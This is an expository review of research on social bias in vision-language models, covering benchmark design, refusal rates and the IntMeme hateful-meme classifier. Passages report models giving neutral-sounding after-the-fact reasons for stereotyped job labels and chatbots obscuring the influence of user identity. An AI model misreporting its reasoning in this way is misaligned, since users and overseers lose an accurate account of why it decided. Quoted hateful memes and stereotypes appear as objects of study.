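A model may avoid openly judging a person and still write differently about that person when helping with another task. *VISBIAS* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built around this contrast. It uses 700 photographs from Google Images, ten for each combination of two genders, five racial groups and seven occupations. Because these are ordinary photographs of different people, the scenes don't match.

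The direct questions were about a person's income, education, politics or religion, or about which of two people earned more. Gemini and LLaVA estimated higher incomes for men. GPT-4V called people Christian whatever their ethnicity, while LLaVA assigned religion by ethnicity. Several commercial models answered the multiple-choice questions only in a simple cipher, and GPT-4o did not answer them even then.

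In the first indirect task, each model wrote 16 descriptions of every photograph, 11,200 in all. Huang and colleagues looked for words that were significantly more common for one group than for a reference group. Several models called people Black or Asian far more readily than they called people white, as COCO's caption writers had. Gemini and LLaVA used "doctor" significantly more often for men, and LLaVA and Midjourney used "nurse" significantly more often for women. This is hard to attribute to the photographs, which show as many female doctors as male doctors and as many male nurses as female nurses.

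Many other words probably reflect what was in the photographs. Across several models, "pasta" was typical of descriptions of white people and "laptop" of descriptions of Asian people. No familiar stereotype connects white people with pasta, and a few pictures of white cooks with plates of it would be enough to produce the result. Matched images would rule out this explanation because the pasta would be in every version.

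The second indirect task contained no picture of a person. Huang and colleagues drew up a personal-information form with 20 entries, such as age, race, religion and hobbies. They filled in five at random, turned the form into an image and asked the model to guess the rest. For each entry they compared the answers overall, P, with the answers on forms where some other entry had a particular value, P_c, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

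D(P ‖ P_c) = Σ P(k) log [P(k) / P_c(k)],

where the sum runs over the possible answers k. It is zero if the other entry makes no difference. With natural logarithms, an even split between two answers that becomes 97 to 3 gives about 1.08. Huang and colleagues kept the 370 pairs of entries with a divergence of at least 1. All the models that completed the task tied particular ethnic groups to particular religions, for example Asian people to Buddhism.

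Each model filled in only 400 forms, so an uncommon value might appear on just a handful of them, which can produce a large divergence by chance. The task also measures associations between words, because it shows the models only text. It is useful evidence about how these models handle language, but it doesn't show how they react to a face.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the models show modest bias when questioned directly and stronger bias in indirect tasks. Their measurements support this only loosely, because they scored the tasks on different scales. PAIRS offers a cleaner comparison because it used the same models and images for direct questions and free writing. There too, the models associated Black men with crime only in free writing. But PAIRS also found strong gender bias when it asked directly about jobs. Models may show little bias under direct questioning mainly where the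 stereotype is notorious, as with race and crime, perhaps because developers have trained against it.

### Stories that are more alike

The tests so far check for particular words. Social psychologists also study homogeneity bias, a form of stereotyping in which people see the members of a group as much alike. In *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, BLIP-3, Ovis1.6 and Llama-3.2 for this bias.

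They used 40 portraits of real people, ten each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, all with a neutral expression and the same background, lighting and pose. For every portrait, each model wrote 50 short stories about the person's typical day. A separate group of 415 people rated how male or female, and how Black or white, the faces looked on a seven-point scale. These ratings measure how typical each face is of its group, which a label can't do.

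To measure how alike two stories are, Lee and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a sentence encoder that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers. For the lists u and v of two stories, the cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the stories have little in common. They compared stories about different people of the same group. A statistical model then estimated the effect of gender, race and typicality, while allowing each pair of portraits its own baseline. Since the result can depend on the encoder, as it did with LIC, they used three versions of Sentence-BERT and reported only what at least two of them showed.

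All four models wrote more similar stories about women than about men, by at least 0.19 standard deviations. The stories were also more alike when the faces looked more typical of their gender. Three models wrote more similar stories about white people than about Black people, the reverse of what Lee and colleagues had predicted, and the fourth showed no difference. How typically Black or white the faces looked had no consistent effect on similarity.

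The topics of the stories showed little stereotyping. No topic separated women from men in all four models. The only consistent racial difference was that stories about Black people featured basketball more often, and in two models this link was stronger for faces that looked more typically Black. A check for stereotyped content would have found almost none in the stories about women, even though they varied less than those about men.

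Ten faces per group is a small sample, and the ten women may look more alike than the ten men. Stories also leave more room for invention than descriptions do. If descriptions of women are also more alike than descriptions of men, a downstream classifier would have less information to tell one woman from another, even when every sentence is polite and accurate.

### Changing only the face

A generator made every image in PAIRS and in the much larger set of Howard and colleagues, which is a weakness because generators produce stereotypes too. One might give the Black version of a plumber a harder expression or a shabbier wall behind him. Fraser and Kiritchenko accept that small differences remain, but reply that a model whose bias grows because of them has a problem anyway. That is a fair criticism of the model, but it doesn't show that race caused the difference in its output.

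Howard and colleagues checked their result on 4,934 real photographs from the PATA collection. BakLLaVA, the model with the most toxic output, again wrote its most toxic keywords about Black people. The 90th percentile of toxicity was 0.25 for Black men and 0.22 for Black women, against 0.14 to 0.17 for everyone else. But for LLaVA-13b, the figures for Black and Asian people were identical. Using real photographs removes one weakness of the original test but adds another, because these photographs aren't matched.

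In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (January 2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues took 48 real photographs of people in six occupations and used an image editor to change only the face, keeping clothes, pose and background the same. They made ten versions of each photograph, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders, giving 480 images. A pixel comparison confirmed that the changes were concentrated in the face, where the average difference was 0.141, compared with 0.022 elsewhere. Facial expression still changed in about 12 per cent of the images.

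The strongest effects came from a forced choice between two versions of the same photograph. When Chen and colleagues asked which person was likely to have the higher income, the models favoured one group in each pairing, choosing it about 88 to 93 per cent of the time on average, depending on the model. They usually chose men over women, and almost every other group over Black women. But the prompt included an instruction to approximate how people in society might judge, even if that meant using stereotypes. A model that has learned the stereotypes and follows instructions would give these answers, so the test is weak evidence of what it would write without that instruction.

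Two other tasks didn't ask for stereotypes. In one, the model saw a single image and picked a salary bracket and a level of education. Men received higher salary brackets than women, and most other racial groups received lower ones than white people, but many of these gaps were uncertain. Across four models and both questions, the confidence interval for the average gap excluded zero in only one of eight cases for gender and four of eight for race. Chen and colleagues put more weight on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a group's answers and everyone's. Its confidence intervals excluded zero in all eight cases, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the divergence can't be negative and random variation alone pushes it above zero.

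In the last task, each model acted as a hiring manager and recommended a salary, given a face and a short biography. Across all occupations, race had a significant effect for Llama (p < 0.001) but not for GPT-5 (p = 0.055) or Gemini (p = 0.47), and gender had no significant effect for any of the three. Some gaps appeared within single occupations, but their direction varied.

The bias persisted when only the face changed, but less uniformly than the forced choice suggests. The surroundings seem to have inflated some earlier results. When Chen and colleagues put the salary question to Gemini with the unmatched VisBias photographs, the divergence for Black people was 19.4, compared with 3.9 for the edited ones. For education, the divergence was lower with the unmatched photographs, at 2.5 compared with 4.9.

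Face-only editing doesn't remove artefacts entirely either, since a generator still draws the new face. In a check that used a second editor on a quarter of the photographs, the racial salary gap had the same direction with both editors in every case for Gemini, but in only half the cases for GPT and Qwen. None of the tasks asked for a description, so the best-controlled images have tested only choices and salaries. The evidence about descriptions comes from generated scenes, standardised portraits and unmatched photographs.

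### Faithful answers can still be biased

Developers already work to make models stick to what an image shows, which would also reduce bias if bias were just a kind of inaccuracy. *Bias in the Picture* (Narayanan, Khazaie and Raza, 2025) examined whether it is, using 1,343 pairs of a news image and an open question about it. Fifteen models answered the questions, and GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for faithfulness (how far the evidence supports its claims) and for bias (stereotypes, unequal wording or value judgements tied to a group).

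Phi-4 had the highest faithfulness score, 81.7, but also one of the highest bias scores, 17.1. Qwen2.5-VL had the lowest bias score, 9.5, with a faithfulness score of 69.0. Across all fifteen models, the more faithful ones tended to be somewhat more biased (a correlation of about 0.5). Narayanan and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5-VL scored low on bias because it avoided saying anything about people's groups, which also made its answers less informative.

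These scores are rough because the images aren't matched, there are no significance tests, and the judge, GPT-4o, has its own biases. The result is still plausible, because an answer can contain many supported claims and a single loaded one, and it can mention details selectively without making any unsupported claim.

### When a difference is a stereotype

Counterfactual images make it easier to tell which differences in text are fair. The lists from Howard and colleagues contain "braids" and "afro" for Black women, "white-haired" for old men and "overweight" for obese people, which can all describe something visible in one version of the picture but not another. Nothing in the picture shows that someone is "low-income", "bossy" or "lazy". If the clothes and the room are the same, a model that mentions poverty in only one version has inferred it from the person's appearance.

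For questions with a limited set of answers, Fraser and Kiritchenko accept a response that the image doesn't settle the matter, or one based on a real clue, such as an expensive suit, provided the model gives the same answer for all four people. Under this standard, statistics about a group can't justify different answers. Most nurses in the United States are women, so guessing "nurse" for a woman in scrubs will often be right, but a model that guesses differently for a man in scrubs still treats them differently on the same evidence. Lee and colleagues note that the link between Black Americans and basketball partly reflects who plays professionally, but none of their portraits showed a ball.

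Not every inference from one attribute to another is a stereotype. Huang and colleagues had human raters judge their 370 pairs of form entries on a five-point scale of bias. Inferring that a person under 18 is single and a student is reasonable, but the raters marked the unreasonable inference that an athlete is a Christian as biased.

Free writing is harder to judge. Fraser and Kiritchenko question whether anyone wants stories so uniform that a reader couldn't tell which of the four people they describe. Ignoring race can also mean ignoring discrimination, and a story about a Black character who faces it may be truthful. In their data, however, such stories were formulaic. LLaVA gave a Black male runner a childhood in a "low-income neighborhood" and a white female runner successful parents and a private school. Fraser and Kiritchenko doubt that an invented hardship story about a fictional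 person does enough good to justify repeating the stereotype. The case for inventing hardship is even weaker in a description that a classifier will read as evidence, because the hardship would count as a fact about a real person.

Critics such as the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to the whole method, arguing that race isn't a feature that one can switch while the rest of a person's life stays the same. Howard and colleagues agree that this is true of people, but reply that they are changing an image. Their reply holds for what these tests measure, which is the reaction to a face or a body, but the tests can miss other harms. A model that described everyone in a hoodie as suspicious, whatever their race, would pass a test with matched images and still do more harm to whichever group wears hoodies more often.

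## Testing models that refuse questions about people

A test that asks whether a woman in scrubs is a doctor or a nurse works only if the model answers. Many newer models refuse because their developers have added guardrails, which are training or filtering that makes a model decline certain requests. Refusing to guess a stranger's job is often the right response, but the stranger's appearance may still influence what the model writes when nobody asks about the person, and direct questions can't detect that.

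### How often models refuse

In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) measured how often five models refuse. They took 300 random prompts from each of four earlier benchmarks and had people check every output.

The four benchmarks use different questions. In *SB-Bench*, Narnaware, Vayani and colleagues (2025) show several people and ask, for example, which of them is more intelligent. *ModSCAN* (2024) has prompts for locating the person with a certain job or trait in the picture. The VLA-gender benchmark, from *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* (2024), covers personality traits, skills and occupations. The fourth benchmark is PAIRS, the collection of matched scenes. The table gives the percentage of prompts refused.

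| Model | SB-Bench | ModSCAN | VLA-gender | PAIRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 98 | 98 | 81 |
| GPT-5 | 83 | 49 | 97 | 52 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 90 | 94 | 90 | 35 |
| Gemma3-27B | 80 | 61 | 86 | 41 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 80 | 63 | 71 | 61 |

Claude refused almost everything, but GPT-5's refusal rates were not clearly different from those of the three open models. Qwen2.5-VL-32B refused more often than GPT-5 on two of the four benchmarks.

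For these figures, Hirota and colleagues define refusal broadly, as any output that can't be used to compare groups, including "Unsure". On SB-Bench the correct answer is always that the picture doesn't give enough information, so Claude's 100 per cent refusal rate may mean that it answered every question correctly. The table shows how often a benchmark fails to produce a comparison, not how often a guardrail blocks an answer.

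### What missing answers do to a bias score

If a model refuses 98 per cent of 300 prompts, six answers remain. If three are about men and three about women, changing one answer shifts that group's result by 33 percentage points. Because models don't refuse at random, a bigger sample would not necessarily solve this.

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, showed six models pictures of people from five racial groups and found refusal rates between 0 and 64.7 per cent. The highest rate was Phi-3.5-Vision's, for questions about Asian people. Liao and colleagues used only ten generated images per group, though for Phi-3.5-Vision and Qwen2-VL the gap between groups also appeared with real photographs. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, asked two models to alter faces to reflect a different race or sexual orientation and found that refusals can also vary between identical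 requests.

The prompt also affects how often a model refuses. *Refusal as Silence* (2024) reports that GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, refused to classify the gender of people in photographs 39.7 per cent of the time when the prompt included the persona of a Black transgender person, and 25.4 per cent of the time with a Hispanic non-binary persona.

Researchers can drop refusals before scoring or score them with the other responses. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, show that both choices can hide unequal treatment. They gave small models text-only prompts about Americans and North Koreans, many with a history of mental illness. In one of their two datasets, Llama 3.1 refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. Dropping the refusals removes this difference from the data. Keeping them makes the treatment of North Koreans look better,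 because most scoring tools rate a polite refusal as unbiased. On one word list, keeping them lowered the average bias score for North Koreans from 2.16 to 1.95 times the American score.

Another word list, HurtLex, seemed to detect the difference, but only because it contains the word "can" and the program split "can't" in two. Some refusals may reflect caution about sanctions on North Korea. The scoring problem is the same whatever the cause, and Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates by group, separately from the bias in the answers.

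When models refuse some questions, the answers they do give may also be unusually stereotyped. In a text-only test of decision-making, *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) found that models trained for safety refused 16.1 per cent of prompts on average, and almost always chose the stereotypical option when they answered. But one of these models, Claude Haiku 4.5, mostly chose against the stereotype on a question-answering task, so the format of a test can reverse the result.

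### A photograph unrelated to the request

Hirota and colleagues avoid refusals by attaching a photograph as if it showed the user, then requesting something unrelated to the person in it. If the model's output differs between groups of users, the difference must come from the photograph. None of the five models in the table refused any of these requests.

The photographs come from FairFace, a collection of face images with labels for gender and seven racial groups. When comparing men with women, Hirota and colleagues matched the two sets on race and age. They used three tasks:

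- **Stories.** The prompt mentions the user's attached photo and then asks for a short piece of fiction about "an imaginary person". The text has to state the character's job, education, wealth, family situation and personality, among other things. Each model wrote 500 stories per group.
- **Explanations.** The model explains 120 college-level terms, such as "torque" or "fugue", in three to five sentences. A language model, Qwen3-32B, then picks the most technical explanation from a set with one for each group.
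- **Exam questions.** The model answers multiple-choice questions in six college science subjects, and the researchers compare its accuracy across groups.

All three tasks use a score based on total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. For distributions P and Q over the same options,

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(i) − Q(i)|.

The distance between P and Q is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In the story task, P is each user group's share of the stories with a certain job, and Q is an even split, 1/k for each of k groups. Hirota and colleagues divide the distance by its maximum, 1 − 1/k, and multiply by 100, so the score runs from 0 to 100 for any number of groups.

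Here is an invented example with two jobs, in stories for 500 male and 500 female users.

| Job | Stories for men | Stories for women | Shares | TVD | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 40 | 10 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.30 | 60 |
| Teacher | 45 | 55 | 0.45 and 0.55 | 0.05 | 10 |

For mechanics, the distance is ½ × (|0.8 − 0.5| + |0.2 − 0.5|) = 0.3, and dividing by ½ gives 0.6. The average for the two jobs is 35.

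Every job counts equally in this average, however rare, and the formula doesn't correct for chance. A job that appears in only one story scores 100. If a coin toss decided whether each character was a man or a woman, a job that appears in ten stories would score about 25 on average, and one that appears in 100 would score about 8. A positive score therefore doesn't prove bias, and a model that invents a wider range of jobs will tend to score higher.

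### Scores for 20 models

The table shows the scores of the four commercial models and the range for the 16 open ones. The exam columns leave out three open models that answered little better than chance.

| Model | Stories: gender | Stories: race | Explanations: gender | Explanations: race | Exams: gender | Exams: race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.5 | 16.8 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
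| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3 | 19.5 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.6 | 17.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 26.3 | 21.2 | 6.9 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Open models | 21.4–48.0 | 21.9–27.8 | 2.3–14.4 | 3.8–6.4 | 0.9–3.4 | 0.7–3.0 |

On stories, GPT-5 scored lower than all 16 open models for both gender and race, but three of the open models scored lower than GPT-4o for gender. Hirota and colleagues nevertheless describe commercial models as consistently less biased.

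The stories contain familiar stereotypes. GPT-4o wrote about a mechanic for a male user and a nurse for a female one, and about a middle-class character for a white user and a poor one for a Black user. The gender score for jobs alone was 18.9 for GPT-5 and 71.7 for InternVL3.5-14B. Chance could account for a good part of GPT-5's score but can't easily explain InternVL3.5-14B's.

The evidence from explanations is weaker. If the judge chose at random, the gender score would still be at least about 2, close to what several models got. Hirota and colleagues report that men received the more technical explanation 90 per cent of the time in computer science. That can't be typical, because the highest gender score for any model in that subject, 17.5, corresponds to a split of about 59 to 41. The judge seems reliable on clear cases, as it agreed with human evaluators on 97 of 100 pairs.

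On exams, the differences were tiny. GPT-5's gender score was 0.5, which means an average gap of at most one percentage point. For comparison, accuracies of 81 and 79 per cent would give a score of 1.25.

Hirota and colleagues conclude that bias increases as tasks become more open-ended, because the average score was 27.2 for stories, 4.7 for explanations and 1.5 for exams. But the same amount of bias could produce very different scores for stories and exams, because a story score averages over many jobs and traits, some of them rare, while an exam score compares two accuracies.

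They also looked for reasons some models scored lower. Size didn't explain the lower scores, and neither did general ability, except on exams. Safety training alone doesn't seem to be enough, because Gemma3 had such training and often scored worse than models without it. They suggest that commercial developers reduce bias by monitoring and updating their models after release, but they didn't test this.

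### Newer models

The four commercial models in this test date from 2024 and 2025. Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet (2026), in *Melange*, tested 23 open models in October 2026, including two from the recent Qwen3.6 family. They adapted BBQ, a 2022 text benchmark in which two people appear in a scene and a question invites a stereotyped guess. For example, a European man and a Black man both approach someone outside a theatre, and the question is who was trying to buy drugs. The correct answer is always "unknown". Rezaei and colleagues generated pictures of such scenes and calculated the share of neutral answers. A response that Hirota and colleagues would count as a refusal therefore counts as fair here.

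Every model gave fewer neutral answers to the pictures than to the text. The share fell by an average of 29 percentage points, ranging from 10 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B to 53 for InternVL3.5-38B. The models identified the relevant attributes in the pictures with 90 to 95 per cent accuracy, so a failure to recognise them doesn't explain the drop. When the models chose a person, they picked the stereotypical answer about three-quarters of the time.

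Part of the drop may occur simply because BBQ is well known and models have learned to answer "unknown" to its wording. That would inflate the text scores, but the guesses about the pictures would still be a problem. Rezaei and colleagues acknowledge that a high share of neutral answers is also ambiguous, since a model may simply tend to abstain.

### Stereotype or personalisation

A chatbot that adapts to its user isn't necessarily biased. Hirota and colleagues leave the character's gender and race out of the story score for this reason, since a user might like a character who resembles them. They argue that other differences can't be harmless personalisation, because you can't tell from a face what a person knows or enjoys. A model that simplifies an explanation for a woman has inferred her knowledge from her gender, which is stereotyping.

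The argument is sound, but the prompts make the results harder to interpret. The request for an explanation includes the phrase "so that I can understand it", which encourages the model to adapt to the user, and the photograph is the only information it has about the user. Its use of the photograph is therefore less surprising, though it still has to rely on a stereotype to do so.

The story scores also combine two effects, matching a character's gender to the user's and stereotyping characters by gender. If a model gives men male characters and then makes male characters mechanics, the stereotype is about the characters, and it affects the score only because their gender follows the user's. A model that wrote about women for every user could score close to zero even if those women were heavily stereotyped.

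*Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect in text-only chatbots. The models gave racially stereotypical recommendations whether users stated their identity or revealed it through indirect cues. When users asked about the influence of identity, the models' replies obscured it. The paper argues that chatbots should disclose this influence.

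### What the test can say about a describer

Asking a model to "describe the image in detail" also avoids refusals, and is much closer to what it does when it supplies text to a classifier. Hirota and colleagues object to such tests because the objects and backgrounds in images differ between groups, as they do in COCO.

To show that testing models with stories is less sensitive to image content, Hirota and colleagues gave InternVL3-14B close-up faces and then ordinary COCO photographs. The vocabulary of its descriptions changed far more than that of its stories. But a description should change when the picture contains different things, so this result doesn't show that stories are a better test of bias. With matched images, such as those in PAIRS, researchers can avoid this problem and still use descriptions.

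A low story score gives developers little assurance that a model will describe strangers without bias. Scores on the three tasks were barely correlated with one another (between −0.11 and 0.21), so there is little reason to expect them to predict bias in descriptions. A model can also get a low score by ignoring the photograph, which it can't do when describing someone. A score well above chance is more informative, because it shows that the model infers a person's group from their face and associates that group with certain jobs or incomes without being asked to.

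Refusals are also a problem when the text goes to a classifier, which then receives something like "I can't assist with that request" instead of a description, perhaps more often for one group than another. Automatic tools could treat such replies differently. In Kashif and colleagues' results, a toxicity classifier flagged none of the refusals, while HurtLex flagged all of them.

### Written reasons that leave out the cue

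In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models (Student Abstract)*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026) looked for hidden bias by asking five small open models to explain their choices. They used 420 FairFace photographs, 30 for each gender in each of seven racial groups. Each model had to pick an occupation from a list of 32, which included "Criminal", first without giving a reason and then with a written one. The prompt told the models to choose "despite the limited context", so declining was not an option.

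The models' guesses matched familiar stereotypes. They chose "Homemaker" and "Social Worker" more often for women, and "Business Owner" and "Criminal" more often for men. Indian women were labeled "Homemaker" and "Social Worker" more often than any other group of women. Asking the models for a reason didn't remove the pattern. Across all five models, the number of "Criminal" labels fell from 8 to 5, but these counts are too small to show an improvement.

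The models mostly cited neutral reasons, such as a smile, a "thoughtful expression" or a "professional demeanor". In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-3B labelled a smiling man an engineer because he looked friendly and confident, and a smiling woman a homemaker because people often associate smiling with homemakers. Both people were smiling, so the smile can't fully explain the different labels. Desai and colleagues suggest that the models often produce the reason afterwards, to justify a choice influenced by other features of the face.

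Desai and colleagues support this with selected examples. The two smiling people differ in more than gender, and the researchers didn't count how many reasons left out a cue that mattered. A stronger test would change only the face and check whether the job changed while the stated reason stayed the same. Even so, the examples show why reading one explanation at a time may not reveal the bias, since "She is smiling" is true and doesn't give gender as a reason.

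Other reasons were openly stereotyped. Some mentioned a hijab or called the person "African American", while comparable labels for other groups rarely appeared. Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave a turban as a reason for the label "Criminal". Gemma-3-4B gave the same label to an ordinary face photograph of an African man, with the reason that the image "appears to be a police mugshot". That error is obvious from the picture, but a classifier that receives only the text has no way to detect it.

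## A hateful-meme classifier that reads an interpretation beside the image

A classifier that has the picture as well as the text could in principle distinguish an ordinary portrait from a mugshot. *Demystifying Hateful Content* (Hee and Lee, 2025) describes IntMeme, a system of this kind for hateful memes. A vision-language model writes an interpretation of each meme, and a smaller classifier reads that interpretation together with the meme. Hee and Lee wanted the interpretation to make the label more accurate and to explain it to human moderators.

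### From meme to label

IntMeme processes a meme in four steps.

1. A vision-language model, either mPLUG-Owl or InstructBLIP, writes a caption for the picture.
2. A second prompt gives the same model this caption and the words printed on the meme. It asks for "the conveyed message and any potential bias" in a paragraph of three sentences.
3. Two encoders turn the material into vectors (lists of numbers). FLAVA, a model for images with text, encodes the picture and its printed words. RoBERTa, a text-only model, encodes the interpretation.
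4. The system joins the two vectors end to end, and a single output layer computes the label.

Hee and Lee trained the encoders and the output layer on labelled memes, but used the vision-language model without further training. The model isn't given the correct label when it writes an interpretation, and a request for "any potential bias" makes it more likely to report some, even in a harmless meme. mPLUG-Owl also received instructions to act as a moderator's assistant and report possible prejudice. Words such as "stereotype" are therefore likely to appear in interpretations of both hateful and harmless memes.

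The output layer computes

O = σ(Wᵀ[M, G] + b),

where M is the vector for the meme, G is the vector for the interpretation, and [M, G] is the two joined together. W and b are learned numbers, and σ turns the results into values between 0 and 1. O contains one value for "hateful" and one for "not hateful", and the larger one decides the label. (Hee and Lee call σ a softmax in their text but write a sigmoid in their formula. Both give the same label.)

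With only one layer, the calculation splits into separate parts. Subtracting the "not hateful" score from the "hateful" score, before σ, gives

s = w_M · M + w_G · G + c,

and the label is "hateful" when s is positive. FLAVA computes M without the interpretation, and RoBERTa computes G without the picture. Replacing one interpretation with another therefore changes s by the same amount whatever the picture shows.

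Hee and Lee included the meme's own vector so that IntMeme would depend less on misleading interpretations, and strong evidence from the meme can outweigh a misleading one. But IntMeme has no step that could detect when an interpretation describes something the picture doesn't show.

### One meme, two wordings

In this invented example, a meme shows a car in a swimming pool with the words "She said she could park". It mocks women, so the correct label is "hateful". The meme contributes 0.3 to s, and the constant c is −0.5. The last column of the table gives s as a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

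| Interpretation | Meme | Interpretation's part | Constant | s | Probability of "hateful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The meme relies on the stereotype that women drive badly." | 0.3 | 1.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| "The meme is about how badly women drive." | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 0.31 |

The picture and the printed words are the same in both rows, but the label changes from "hateful" to "not hateful". The classifier misses the meme because the interpretation calmly repeats the stereotype as fact.

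The classifier could also make the opposite error and flag a meme that attacks nobody. This could happen if RoBERTa's vector also added about 1.2 for an accurate interpretation of a meme that mocks such jokes. Both errors are possible under the formula, but we can't tell from it how often they happen.

### How much the interpretation helps

Hee and Lee measured each part's contribution by training versions of IntMeme without the other. The table shows the results with mPLUG-Owl on three collections of memes, averaged over five training runs. The scores are AUROC, the same measure as the AUC used for the COCO captions, so guessing would score 50.

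| Memes | Interpretation alone | Meme alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's research collection | 77.3 | 78.5 | 81.5 |
| MAMI (misogyny) | 77.6 | 80.7 | 81.9 |
| HarMeme (COVID-19) | 88.7 | 88.3 | 89.4 |

The interpretation alone was almost as useful as the meme. Using both added 3 points on the Facebook memes but only about 1 point on the other two collections, where scores varied by about as much between training runs. With InstructBLIP, adding the interpretation lowered the score on HarMeme from 88.3 to 88.0. The gain on the Facebook memes also looks smaller in accuracy, which rose from 70.3 to 71.5 per cent, or about six more correct labels in a test set of 500.

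It isn't clear that the discussion of bias produced the gain. PromptHate, an earlier system that gives a language model a plain caption in place of the picture, scored 76.8 on the Facebook memes in the same comparison, close to the 77.3 for interpretations alone. The full IntMeme also has a second encoder, which may help regardless of what text it reads. Testing a version in which RoBERTa reads a neutral caption would distinguish these explanations, but Hee and Lee didn't include one.

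Hee and Lee also tried giving the interpretation to FLAVA along with the meme, which would allow the model to compare the two. This version scored 79.5, two points below the version with separate encoders. They take this as a reason to keep the encoders separate, but the separation also prevents IntMeme from checking the interpretation against the meme.

Three university students rated the interpretations of 150 memes on a five-point scale. The average rating was 3.78 for clarity but only 3.21 for accuracy and 3.15 for helpfulness. Sixty-six interpretations averaged 3 or lower for accuracy, and 71 did for helpfulness.

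All 150 memes were hateful, so the ratings don't measure how often the prompt led a model to find prejudice in a harmless meme, which is the error most likely to get an innocent post removed.

### Two published interpretations

Hee and Lee print two full interpretations by mPLUG-Owl. They picked the memes at random from hateful ones that FLAVA misclassified when used alone and IntMeme classified correctly. This selection can show how an interpretation might help, but it leaves out every meme for which the interpretation led to a wrong label.

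One meme shows a young girl with a gun and the words "white kids dreaming". According to the interpretation, the meme makes a stereotypical link between white people and guns and violence. Hee and Lee judge that the interpretation captures the meme's hateful implication.

The other meme shows a crowd with rainbow flags, and its text asks when the reader last saw so many mentally ill people on a street. It attacks LGBT people by calling them mentally ill. According to the interpretation, the meme's message seems to be that the crowd suggests "a high prevalence of mental illness in the community", which may be a cause for concern. The interpretation ends with a warning against stigma towards people with mental disorders.

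The interpretation does not mention gay, lesbian or transgender people. It turns an insult into a remark about public health, then defends a different group from the one the meme attacks. Hee and Lee acknowledge that this misunderstanding completely changes the hateful message, but IntMeme still labelled the meme correctly.

*Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) argues that a hateful meme combines a presupposed judgement about who is good or bad with a false claim. Its example shows a white police officer and a Black child in a friendly handshake, with the words "good guy police officer, capturing them young". The text presupposes that the child belongs to a criminal group, and the word "capturing" misdescribes the handshake. By this standard, an interpretation of the rainbow-flag meme should state that the meme presents the marchers as bad and that its claim about them is false. mPLUG-Owl's interpretation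 repeats the claim without stating either.

### What the word weights explain

To find out which words affected the label, Hee and Lee used LIME, a general method for explaining a single prediction. LIME makes many copies of a text, deletes random words from each, and records the classifier's score for every copy. It then fits a simple formula to the results:

score ≈ β₀ + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + … + βₙzₙ,

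where zⱼ is 1 if word j is still in the copy and 0 if it isn't. The number βⱼ is the weight of that word. If copies with the word "ill" score 0.8 on average and otherwise similar copies without it score 0.6, the weight of "ill" is about 0.2.

For the meme with the gun, the words with high weights included "white", "dangerous", "school" and "violence". For the rainbow-flag meme, they included "mentally", "mental" and "ill".

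Hee and Lee conclude that the interpretation helps to explain the decision. They point out that many of the influential words don't appear on the meme, so nobody could have found them just by looking at it. This is true of "dangerous" and "violence". But "mentally" and "ill" are printed on the rainbow-flag meme and the interpretation repeats them, so they reached the output layer twice, through FLAVA and through RoBERTa.

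The same weights are also consistent with RoBERTa using a stereotype to reach the right answer. mPLUG-Owl copied the insult from the meme into its interpretation, and RoBERTa may have given the meme a higher score because it learned in training that talk of mental illness often accompanies hateful memes. In that case, the explanation would give a moderator the wrong idea of who was under attack.

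LIME can't show which of these accounts is right. It measures how much the score changes when a word is removed, but not why the word matters. Deleting single words is also a poor test of framing, because changing "the meme says that the marchers are ill" into "the meme falsely says that the marchers are ill" requires adding a word, and LIME only removes them.

A harmless meme would be more informative. Suppose a mental health charity posts a picture of two friends on a bench with the words "One in four of us will be mentally ill. Ask how they are." A classifier that recognises prejudice should give this post a low score, but one that has learned to associate words about mental illness with hate may flag it. People with mental illnesses would then be among those who lose their posts. Hee and Lee show word weights only for the two hateful memes, so their results can't rule out that the classifier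 has learned this association.

Another check would compare the weights with the detail that makes a meme hateful. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) collected 9,895 memes with notes on whether the decisive detail is in the text, the picture or both. Researchers could use such notes to count how often a classifier gives the most weight to something else.

### Memes that criticise a stereotype

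Tests of other models give some idea of how a classifier might treat the charity's post. For *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) made 5,000 memes from 500 templates, each with ten versions that name different groups, such as Muslims, women, immigrants or disabled people. The templates cover 25 techniques. Some disguise a hateful message, for example as an equation. Others are harmless but resemble hate, including counterspeech, which argues against hate.

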